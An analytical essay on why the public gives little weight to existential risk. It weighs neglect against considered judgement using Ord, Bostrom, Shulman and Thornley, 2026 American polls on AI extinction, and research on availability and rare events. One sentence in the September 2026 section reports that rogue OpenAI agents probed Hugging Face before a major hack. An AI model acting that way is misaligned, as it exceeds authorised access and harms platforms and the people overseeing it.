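# Why people give little weight to existential risk: failure to notice or considered judgement

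## What counts as neglect, and which explanations must be told apart

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. The most commonly cited sources are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Worry about such dangers is about as old as the atomic bomb. Three days after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell began an essay on what the bomb meant for humanity's future, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Precipice* (2020). But most people have given the subject little thought for most of the time since. In polls taken in 2026, most Americans agreed that AI may threaten human survival, yet few ranked it among their top issues.

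People who consider existential risk pressing often say that others give it little weight because they have failed to notice it. But many people may have noticed the risk, considered it and reached a different view. To distinguish these explanations, we need defined terms and a standard for how much attention would be enough.

### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines existential risk as a threat of premature extinction, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Ord's two examples of a catastrophe short of extinction are a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and a totalitarian world state that nobody can overthrow. The Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of Europeans, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because European civilisation survived.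 Ord also compares humanity to a child, who would recover from a broken arm but would lose her whole future in a fatal fall.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to", and Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that the popular approach treats failure to reach a technologically maximal future as a catastrophe in itself. Someone can accept this objection and still fear extinction, which is the clearest case and the one most surveys cover.

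Salience is how readily a subject comes to mind without a prompt. Almost everyone agrees that house fires are dangerous, but the smoke alarm's battery rarely comes to mind when they write a shopping list. Issue priority is the rank a person gives one problem against others. A family may want both a new boiler and a sound roof, and mend the roof first. A considered judgement is a view that a person can give reasons for and still holds after receiving information, being prompted and having time to reflect. A shopper makes a considered judgement by turning down the extended warranty on a washing machine after reading the terms, pricing a repair and sleeping on it. A shopper who turns it down because they are in a hurry gives the same answer without having made a considered judgement.

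Survey researchers measure salience with open questions, which people answer in their own words. Closed questions, which offer a list or a scale, don't measure salience because they remind people of the topic.

### Too little, compared with what?

Writers on existential risk often use comparisons to show how little effort goes into reducing it. Ord points out that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons has a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run, and that the world spends more on ice cream than on keeping its own technologies from destroying it. Bostrom counted academic papers in 2012 and found more on dung beetles than on human extinction. These comparisons don't establish that the effort is too small, because nobody thinks spending on ice cream is the right benchmark. People underweight a danger only if they give it less weight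 than some standard requires, so anyone who says they do has to state that standard.

The least demanding one counts only people now alive. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people in the world, the gain is 8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 expected lives. This figure is an average, since the measure has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and will otherwise make no difference. The full figure applies only if the catastrophe would otherwise come soon. If the catastrophe were eighty years away, the figure would be smaller, because most people now alive would have died of something else by then.

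The calculation also leaves out the measure's price. At $8.2 billion, the measure would cost $10,000 per expected life saved, which is cheap. At $8.2 trillion, it would cost $10 million per expected life saved, close to the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation uses when deciding whether a safety rule is worth having.

The answer is very different if future people count. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 more human lives. The same cut in risk of 0.01 percentage points would then be worth a trillion expected lives, over a million times the figure for people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that this assumes a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. A government could therefore do everything that the safety of its living citizens justifies and still seem reckless by Bostrom's standard.

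Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out the modest standard in detail for the United States. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, which need not end humanity, and borrow most of their probabilities. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these give about 1.85 per cent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

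Shulman and Thornley propose to reduce this risk through better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They estimate that these precautions would cost under $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They price those lives using the value of a statistical life, a figure derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Applying a discount rate (the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones) of 7 per cent for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Shulman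 and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more "even if future generations do not matter at all".

They prefer this to the longtermist argument, which holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject that premise. A government that acted on it would also have to cut things like pensions, medical care and parks for minuscule reductions in risk, and would soon lose its voters' support.

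The modest calculation also has weaknesses. Its risk estimates are other people's judgement calls, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative. They support the 0.1-point cut in risk with a thought experiment rather than a derivation, asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and agree that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. With their other cautious numbers unchanged, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves the cautious version little margin, though they think 0.5 points is the better estimate. If a critic puts the risk at a tenth of the figure they use and assumes that the package removes the same fraction of it, the cut falls to 0.01 points and the benefit to about $65 billion, far below the cost. Shulman and Thornley partly answer this by arguing that the pandemic measures pay for themselves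 by preventing outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19, whatever one thinks of extinction.

A critic may also doubt that a price for a life estimated from bicycle helmet purchases and wages in dangerous jobs applies to the death of most of humanity, or may favour a different discount rate. A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without ranking first, because others may pass by a wider margin. The calculation makes a decent case that the United States spends too little on preventing such a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that voters should put extinction above the cost of housing.

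### Four explanations

Suppose people fall short of even the modest standard. One explanation is that they have not been thinking about the danger. Another is that they noticed it and judged it unlikely or distant. Or they may have judged that humanity's survival has no special value, so that the lost future adds little or nothing to the badness of the deaths. They may also believe in the danger and fear it, but set it aside because dwelling on it is unpleasant or because it seems like somebody else's job.

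These make different predictions about what people will say and do.

| Explanation | Open question | Short prompt | New information | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Almost nobody names the danger | Concern rises sharply | Concern rises or falls with the facts | The new level of concern lasts |
| Judged unlikely or distant | Few name it, and those who do give low odds or a late date | Little change | Views move if the facts bear on odds or timing | Stable while the odds look the same |
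| Survival has no special value | Some may name it, as a cause of many deaths | Little change | New odds alter worry about deaths, not the value placed on survival | Stable, with reasons |
| Believed but set aside | Few name it, some with unease | Fear surfaces at once; priority hardly moves | Facts about the danger add fear; a way to help adds action | Fear persists; action waits for something useful to do |

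Open questions cannot settle the matter alone, because people who do not mention the risk could fit any row of the table. The short prompt is the best test for identifying people who had not noticed the risk, provided that it only reminds them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare catastrophes that kill most of humanity with one that kills everyone. Some respondents were asked to remember the long-term consequences. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, describes this as adding no new information, since respondents could have drawn the same inferences unaided. Others were given new information, that survivors would go on to a near-perfect world. If the reminder changes people's answers, they had not been thinking about the future, but if only the description of a near-perfect world does, they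 may have thought about the future and expected little good.

Even a plain reminder hints at which answer the researcher would like. A commenter from The Unjournal, a group that commissions evaluations of research, compared the framings in this experiment to leading a witness. A change of answer within the same five minutes is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind. This makes the last column of the table more important than the other columns, though few researchers have the resources to fill it in.

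The view that humanity's survival has no special value does not by itself explain indifference to existential risk. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born still has reason to prevent 8.2 billion deaths, including their own. They fall short of Bostrom's standard but may still meet the modest one. To be indifferent, they would also have to believe that a catastrophe is unlikely, that it is far off, or that nothing would help.

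More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2020) of *The Precipice* argues against Ord's equal concern for people billions of years away: "I'm not willing to be a pure altruist." That looks like a considered judgement. But the reviewer had also meant to give the book high priority, and published nearly eight months late because the pandemic and politics felt more urgent, partly because other people were talking about them so much. The reviewer calls these "not quite good enough reasons" to put such topics ahead of existential risk. A survey that allowed only one answer would miss either the reviewer's objection on principle or their admitted failure to prioritise a subject they thought important.

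People can also hold a steady view without having reasoned about it, out of habit or loyalty, or because nobody has ever challenged them. Ord writes that when he was young he consoled himself with the thought that extinction might not be bad, because nobody would be left to suffer. He later recognised this as Epicurus's argument that death does not harm the dead, and rejected it because a death can be bad by cutting off future good. The young Ord could have given an interviewer his reason, and perhaps the same reason a year later, but he had not tested it, and much of its appeal was the comfort it gave. Bostrom quotes a similar worry from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had noticed that people who would never hurt a child respond to talk of extinction with "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive". Without a follow-up question, it is hard to know whether that is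 a moral position or a way to end the conversation.

### How Schell, Bostrom and Ord explained the neglect

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) mostly described people setting aside their fear of nuclear weapons. He thought that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged an immediate threat to their existence and did nothing about it. Because a nuclear holocaust lies in the future, people can avoid thinking about it, and they feel sick when they try and well again when they stop. He called this denial a kind of sickness but did not sneer at it, because he suspected that it came partly from love of life. Schell also thought that people could fail to notice part of what was at stake, since a mind overwhelmed by billions of deaths may miss "the separate loss of the future generations". Horror alone would not cure either problem, and according to a review in The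 New Republic, he thought it as likely to produce apathy as action. Schell relied on observation of himself and his contemporaries, and had no survey that could distinguish people who avoided thinking about the threat from people who thought deterrence would hold.

Bostrom puts more emphasis on incentives. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country benefits even if it contributes nothing and does best to leave the work to others. Most of the beneficiaries are not yet born and cannot pay for it, so even a world government would capture only a small share of the gain. He adds that the largest risks fit no established research method, and that people show scope insensitivity, meaning their moral concern barely grows with the number of victims. These obstacles can hold back even people who have noticed the danger and take it seriously. They explain why the subject gets little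 funding and research better than they explain why it never comes up in everyday conversation.

Ord's first explanation for people's indifference to existential risk is that they do not yet believe in the threat. He argues that if astronomers found an asteroid with a better than 10 per cent chance of ending humanity later this century, hardly anyone would debate whether to build a defence, so the indifference must come more from disbelief than from doubts about what is at stake. The example does not fully support this conclusion, because the asteroid would kill everyone alive, and people could agree to stop it without valuing humanity's survival for its own sake.

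The rest of Ord's account overlaps with Bostrom's but adds some figures. Britain has under 1 per cent of the world's population, so if it acted alone to reduce existential risk, it would bear the whole cost and get about a hundredth of the benefit. The United States would get about a twentieth and China a fifth. Politicians plan around elections and the news, and no group of voters has a special stake in existential risk. In a passage that Bayesian Investor quotes, Ord says that when he raised the subject with senior politicians and civil servants, he met "genuine deep concern" along with a feeling that the greatest risks were "above my pay grade". Besides scope insensitivity, he cites the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which fails for an event that can have no earlier example.

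Ord also thinks the subject is new, and hopes it will enter common morality as environmental concern did within a few decades. But newness only partly fits the history. In 1982 a million people protested against nuclear arms in New York's Central Park, and Ord says the discussion died away once the Cold War ended and the threat seemed to recede.

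## What people answer when asked about AI and extinction, and what they name unprompted

American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of them thought extinction from AI was likely. Only 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI off their list.

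If 27 in every 100 voters think extinction likely and 25 of those 27 leave AI out, only 2 list it, or about 7 per cent. The other 4 voters who listed AI come from the remaining 73, or about 5 per cent. Because the published percentages are rounded, the actual share could be anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent in the first group and from 3 to 7 per cent in the second. The gap between 7 and 5 per cent is also small enough to be chance. But even allowing for rounding, at least 89 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely put two other issues first.

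The "don't care" in the title is too strong. A voter who puts the cost of living first and health care second may rank AI third. The 6 per cent may not have been thinking of extinction either, since AI also threatens jobs. The order of the questions also matters. If voters chose their issues before the pollster raised extinction, some of them may not have had it in mind, and may have formed their opinion about it only when asked.

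Jain, who runs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it, and then opinion moved fast. The comparison works better for jobs than for extinction. Jobs can disappear one industry at a time, so voters can react after the first losses, but nobody can react after extinction. Voters could only react to an alarming event that falls short of it.

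### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the first of his essays on pacing the frontier. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development of advanced AI. The same newspaper carried a report that rogue agents from OpenAI had probed Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. President Trump dismissed the warnings about existential risk and kept describing AI as an economic and technological priority. Existential risk from AI had mostly interested specialists, but it was suddenly political news, and pollsters began polling the public within days.

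The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent, which the newspaper rounds up to two-thirds. Seventy per cent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump's, so Trump's dismissal of the risk had not persuaded most of his own supporters.

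The other polls that month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The highest figure of the month came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Twenty-five per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

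The 27 per cent from early summer and the 63 and 73 per cent from September came from questions too different to show that the warnings more than doubled the number of worried Americans. Quinnipiac did ask one question in the same form before and after the warnings, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm, well above the share a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53 per cent. So either the warnings did not turn people against AI in general, or people had already turned against it. But this is weak evidence about whether fear of extinction grew, because somebody can fear extinction and still find AI useful at work. YouGov's titles suggest that some kinds of worry did grow, in Britain as well as the United States. *Britons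 are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings.

Some Americans doubt the AI industry's warnings. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, but 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look powerful. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who discount a warning because they suspect a sales pitch have still noticed the danger.

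### Concern since 2023

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023) asks about extinction itself and allows a comparison over a longer period. The full question ends with "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 19 per cent of 20,810 American adults were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figures were 18 and 25 per cent.

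Between those two dates, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If concern had been low only because people had not heard of the danger, the publicity should have raised it. Instead, the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17 to 23 per cent. A year later, concern was lower still. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 in which 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

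Since then liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the shares were 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives. The two groups live in the same country and use the same chatbots, so new facts about AI are unlikely to explain the whole change. Liberals may have come to distrust an industry that Trump champions, and conservatives may have taken their cue from him. An opinion picked up from one's political side is hard to place among the four explanations, because the person has certainly heard of the danger but may never have examined it.

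The parties are much closer on what the government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares in both parties. Majorities of both parties also thought AI is developing too quickly, at 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

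Some of the survey evidence fits a failure to notice. In the late-2024 survey, 36 per cent of all respondents were concerned about extinction, but the figure was 49 per cent among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Familiarity with AI may make people worry more, in which case public concern may grow as more people learn about and use it. But people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. And people who never used AI were less worried about some of the other threats in the YouGov survey too, so part of the gap may come from differences in temperament, age or interest in the news.

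### Likely, at least a moderate risk, concerned

Someone who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 per cent should answer no when asked whether extinction is likely. They may well answer yes when asked whether there is at least a moderate risk, because people usually judge a risk by the size of the harm as well as the odds. Most people would call a 5 per cent chance of dying in an operation a serious risk. They will probably also say they are concerned if asked. This person would then be outside The Argument's 27 per cent and inside both the 63 and the 73 per cent, without having changed their opinion.

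"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret. It may mean that a person worries about the danger, given how probable they think it is, or only that they think the outcome would be terrible, and hardly anyone would say they were unconcerned about the end of the human race. The verbs matter too. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asks whether future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival, which is easier to agree with. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human...* (2026) asked on 10 September whether this was realistic or unrealistic, and the person with the 5 per cent estimate could reasonably choose either answer.

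Survey respondents use even the word "likely" loosely. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine causes was to wipe out humanity. Seventy per cent said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to do so, 67 per cent said the same of a world war, 62 per cent of an act of God, 44 per cent of AI and 36 per cent of a global inability to have children. Alien invasion came last at 25 per cent, about the same as the share of The Argument's voters who expected AI to cause extinction. It is hard to believe that a quarter of American adults seriously expect an alien invasion. Many of them probably meant that they could imagine one, or gave the same answer for every cause. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes.

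| Poll | When and whom | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | 2023, adults | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 adults | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
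| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, 1,202 adults | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Some people seem to bring a general unease about technology to these questions and attach it to whatever the pollster mentions. In early 2026 YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, and 41 per cent were concerned, which is in the same range as the answers about AI in 2023 and 2024.

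The answers a poll offers also affect what people seem to want done. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow development. CBS News also found that Americans favoured slowing AI but not stopping it. Many people who choose a pause when the alternative is to continue would apparently settle for a slowdown.

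The Argument's result is less strange if many of the 27 per cent took the loose wording to mean only that they could imagine AI ending humanity, and so ranked the price of food higher. But the wording is unlikely to account for everyone. Public First's scale offered milder answers, and 17 per cent still chose "almost certain", nearly three times the share of The Argument's voters who put AI in their top two issues. Either those people do not mean what they say, or they think nothing can be done, or this belief has little influence on how they vote.

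### What people name, and what they rank

Since the 1930s Gallup has asked Americans some version of the open question in Gallup (2026): "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" This is a demanding test of concern about extinction from AI, because respondents have to name a single problem that faces the United States now. Someone who is certain that AI will end humanity in 2060 could still correctly answer "inflation".

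In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked an open question that let people name up to five problems, facing the United States or the world, that they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Immigration came first, at 44 per cent of those who named any. AI was not in the top ten, so at most 13 per cent named it, which was the share for taxes in tenth place. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters in October 2025 to name the most important issue in their own words. The economy came up in 36 per cent of answers, and AI was again not among the leading categories.

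Both of those polls came before the September warnings. The polls taken afterwards mostly used closed questions, which produce much higher numbers for AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October in which 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives slightly lower figures for all adults in the same survey, so the figures above probably describe the 925 registered voters among the 1,119 respondents.

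The jump from 6 to 35 per cent is mostly due to how many issues people could choose. Voters in The Argument's poll could choose two. In the AP-NORC survey, the five shares above add up to 337 per cent, so the average respondent called more than three of those five issues important. An issue can get a high share this way without being anyone's first concern. At 35 per cent, AI has become a recognisable election issue, but it still trails the Iran war by 29 points.

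The 35 per cent was not all about extinction either. Many Americans now associate AI with large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent would oppose an AI data centre in their community. EconoTimes reports that in Gallup's survey of 1–19 October, 30 per cent of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 per cent for the situation in Iran. As Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, put it, "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". This fits Jain's view that AI starts to matter to voters when they can see it.

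The issues at the top of the list hardly changed. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war came first in Gallup's October survey. Inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) shows that its importance reached a record on 2–5 October, about three weeks after Public First's respondents had assessed the odds of humanity's destruction. People had reason to put such issues first. The health research group KFF estimated that people who lost a federal subsidy at the end of 2025 would pay 114 per cent more on average to keep the same insurance plan, a bill with a set amount and due date that Congress could reduce.

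Election polls also measure which issues help voters choose between candidates, which is narrower than what voters care about. AI gives them little help with that choice. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. In July, 64 per cent of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote for or against Trump. Someone who is frightened of AI but sees no difference between the parties on it has no reason to call it a voting issue, so polls of issue priority will understate concern about any danger that the parties have not taken sides on.

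### Does silence mean that people have not noticed?

Nearly all Americans must have heard of climate change after decades of news coverage, films and school lessons, yet only 2 per cent named it as the most important issue in Napolitan's open question. A low figure for AI is therefore poor evidence that people haven't heard of the danger. When AP-NORC let people name several problems, 12 per cent mentioned the environment or climate. This suggests that many people have concerns they would rank fourth or fifth, which a question about the single most important problem doesn't capture.

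People have noticed AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78 per cent of Americans say they have heard at least a moderate amount about it, and 67 per cent say they used it at least a few times in the past month. Some may know that it writes emails and raises electricity bills without having heard an argument that it could kill everyone. But by late September 2026 the extinction warnings had been in the news for weeks, and it would be surprising if most voters had missed them entirely.

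Pollsters faced the same puzzle with nuclear war. In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick varied the form of the question about the most important problem facing the country to check whether it was hiding the public's worry. They also found that most Americans thought a nuclear war would not happen or was far off. These people knew the bomb existed, but left nuclear war out of their answers because they judged the danger unlikely or distant.

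That finding counts against Jonathan Schell's account, published four years earlier, in which people sensed an immediate threat and pushed it out of their minds. It doesn't refute the account, because people might also say "It won't happen" to stop thinking about something unbearable, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether they believe it. Still, the simpler reading is that most respondents meant what they said, and nothing in the following decades proved them wrong.

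With AI, disbelief is a plausible reason why many of the 73 per cent of The Argument's voters who did not call extinction likely don't raise it unprompted. It cannot explain why those who did call it likely don't raise it either, but they might think it is far off. A voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity in the next century could sensibly put this year's insurance premium first. None of the main questions in the 2026 polls asked when people expected the catastrophe. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick had an answer about timing for nuclear war, and pollsters could get one for AI by adding a single follow-up question.

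The nuclear comparison has another limit. By 1986 Americans had lived with the bomb for forty years and seen photographs of Hiroshima and films about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Most had time to form a settled opinion, even if they had not examined it closely. Opinion on AI is much newer. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, says it is forming "in real time" and nothing about it is stable, and the sudden split between liberals and conservatives supports this. All of these figures also come from the United States or Britain, and a pattern that depends so much on American party politics may not hold elsewhere.

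The polls therefore rule out the simplest version of the claim that people have failed to notice the danger. In 2026 most Americans said, when asked, that they saw some risk to human survival from AI, and even those who thought extinction likely hardly ever put AI first. A reminder alone would not change those voters' priorities, because they already think extinction is likely. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which people have heard of the danger and agree that it is real when asked, but rarely think about it otherwise.

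## How the mind handles dangers that are rare, vast and without precedent

People may tell a pollster that an existential risk is real and then hardly think about it again, because the habits that work well for everyday risks work badly for this kind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, was the first to make this case at length. Nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about extinction, so he relied on experiments about spelling, drowning birds and insurance. He wrote that psychologists had already tested the obvious objections and found the results robust, but some of those results have since held up better than others.

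### What comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, introduced the availability heuristic, the reliance on examples that come easily to mind. They asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the greater ease of thinking of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, such as "bake". Paying people for accuracy made no difference. About 2,900 participants in the Many Labs 3 project made the same mistake in 2016, according to the *Availability* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

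People do make this mistake, but memory may not be the cause. Only eight consonants appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first, and Tversky and Kahneman took their five from those eight. For most consonants "first" is the right answer, so people who had picked up that rule would get all five wrong without searching their memories. Experiments that vary how hard it feels to recall examples should isolate the cause better, but their results have held up less well. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures, can fully explain 200 significant results from such experiments. The only registered replication fits that conclusion.

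The best-known application to danger is also in doubt. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as those from diabetes. Newspaper coverage had the same slant, so it seemed the likely cause. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed these data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American estimates showed a matching bias, and the pooled data favoured no bias. Pachur suggests that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on the news.

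If he is right, people have less experience to draw on with extinction than with any other danger, since nobody has lost a friend to it. Yudkowsky, like Ord, thought that people would underestimate the risk of extinction because it has no precedent. The nearest precedent may be the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago, which perhaps left only a few thousand people alive, long before writing existed.

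But the availability heuristic can also make people overestimate such a danger. Tversky and Kahneman's definition covers events that are easy to imagine as well as those that are easy to remember, and films make the end of the world easy to imagine. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Films may also help to explain why so many Americans told YouGov that aliens might wipe out humanity. To show that availability explains why people neglect the danger from AI, a researcher would have to show that they rely more on memory than on imagination, and none of these experiments does that.

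### Learning from years in which nothing happens

People learn little about rare events from experience, because most people's experience doesn't include them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how this affects choices in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), which gave gambles to 100 students in Haifa. In one problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Some students read those odds. Others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, before making one choice for real money. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who pressed the buttons. Students typically pressed about 15 times per problem, so many saw the rare outcome seldom or never. When the gamble was a 10 per cent chance of winning 32 points, 18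 of 25 students never saw the prize while sampling.

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across six gambles. Later experiments confirm the effect but find it to be smaller. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports a pooled analysis in which the gap averaged 18.7 points when one option was safe and 7 points when both were risky. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the effect. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses the objection that it comes from sampling error, so that people who have never drawn the bad outcome may be reasoning well from an unrepresentative sample. This dispute matters for theories of the mind, but an unrepresentative sample is enough to make people too relaxed about a real danger.

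If a danger has a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through forty years without it is 0.999^40, or about 96 per cent. If it strikes people separately, about 96 per cent of them will have no instance to remember after forty years, and if it strikes everyone at once, there is a 96 per cent chance that nobody will have one. Forty years without the danger therefore give people almost no evidence of whether its yearly chance is 0.1 per cent or zero. Even a danger with a yearly chance of 1 per cent, which will more likely than not strike within eighty years, has a 67 per cent chance of not striking in forty.

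The risk of human extinction is even harder to judge from experience, because no one would be left to observe it. Anyone who looks back sees a past without it, whether the yearly chance was one in a million or one in fifty. Humanity's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Better evidence has to come from things survivors can observe, such as craters, the fossils of other species and nuclear near misses.

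Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, and they stay despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to leave. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate their calm with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another quiet day after n quiet days at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, someone who has lived there for 20 years, or about 7,300 days, should be over 99.9 per cent sure that tomorrow will be quiet. But the same rule gives only about even odds that the next 20 years will all be quiet, so feeling safe each day, even when justified, may not be a good reason to stay.

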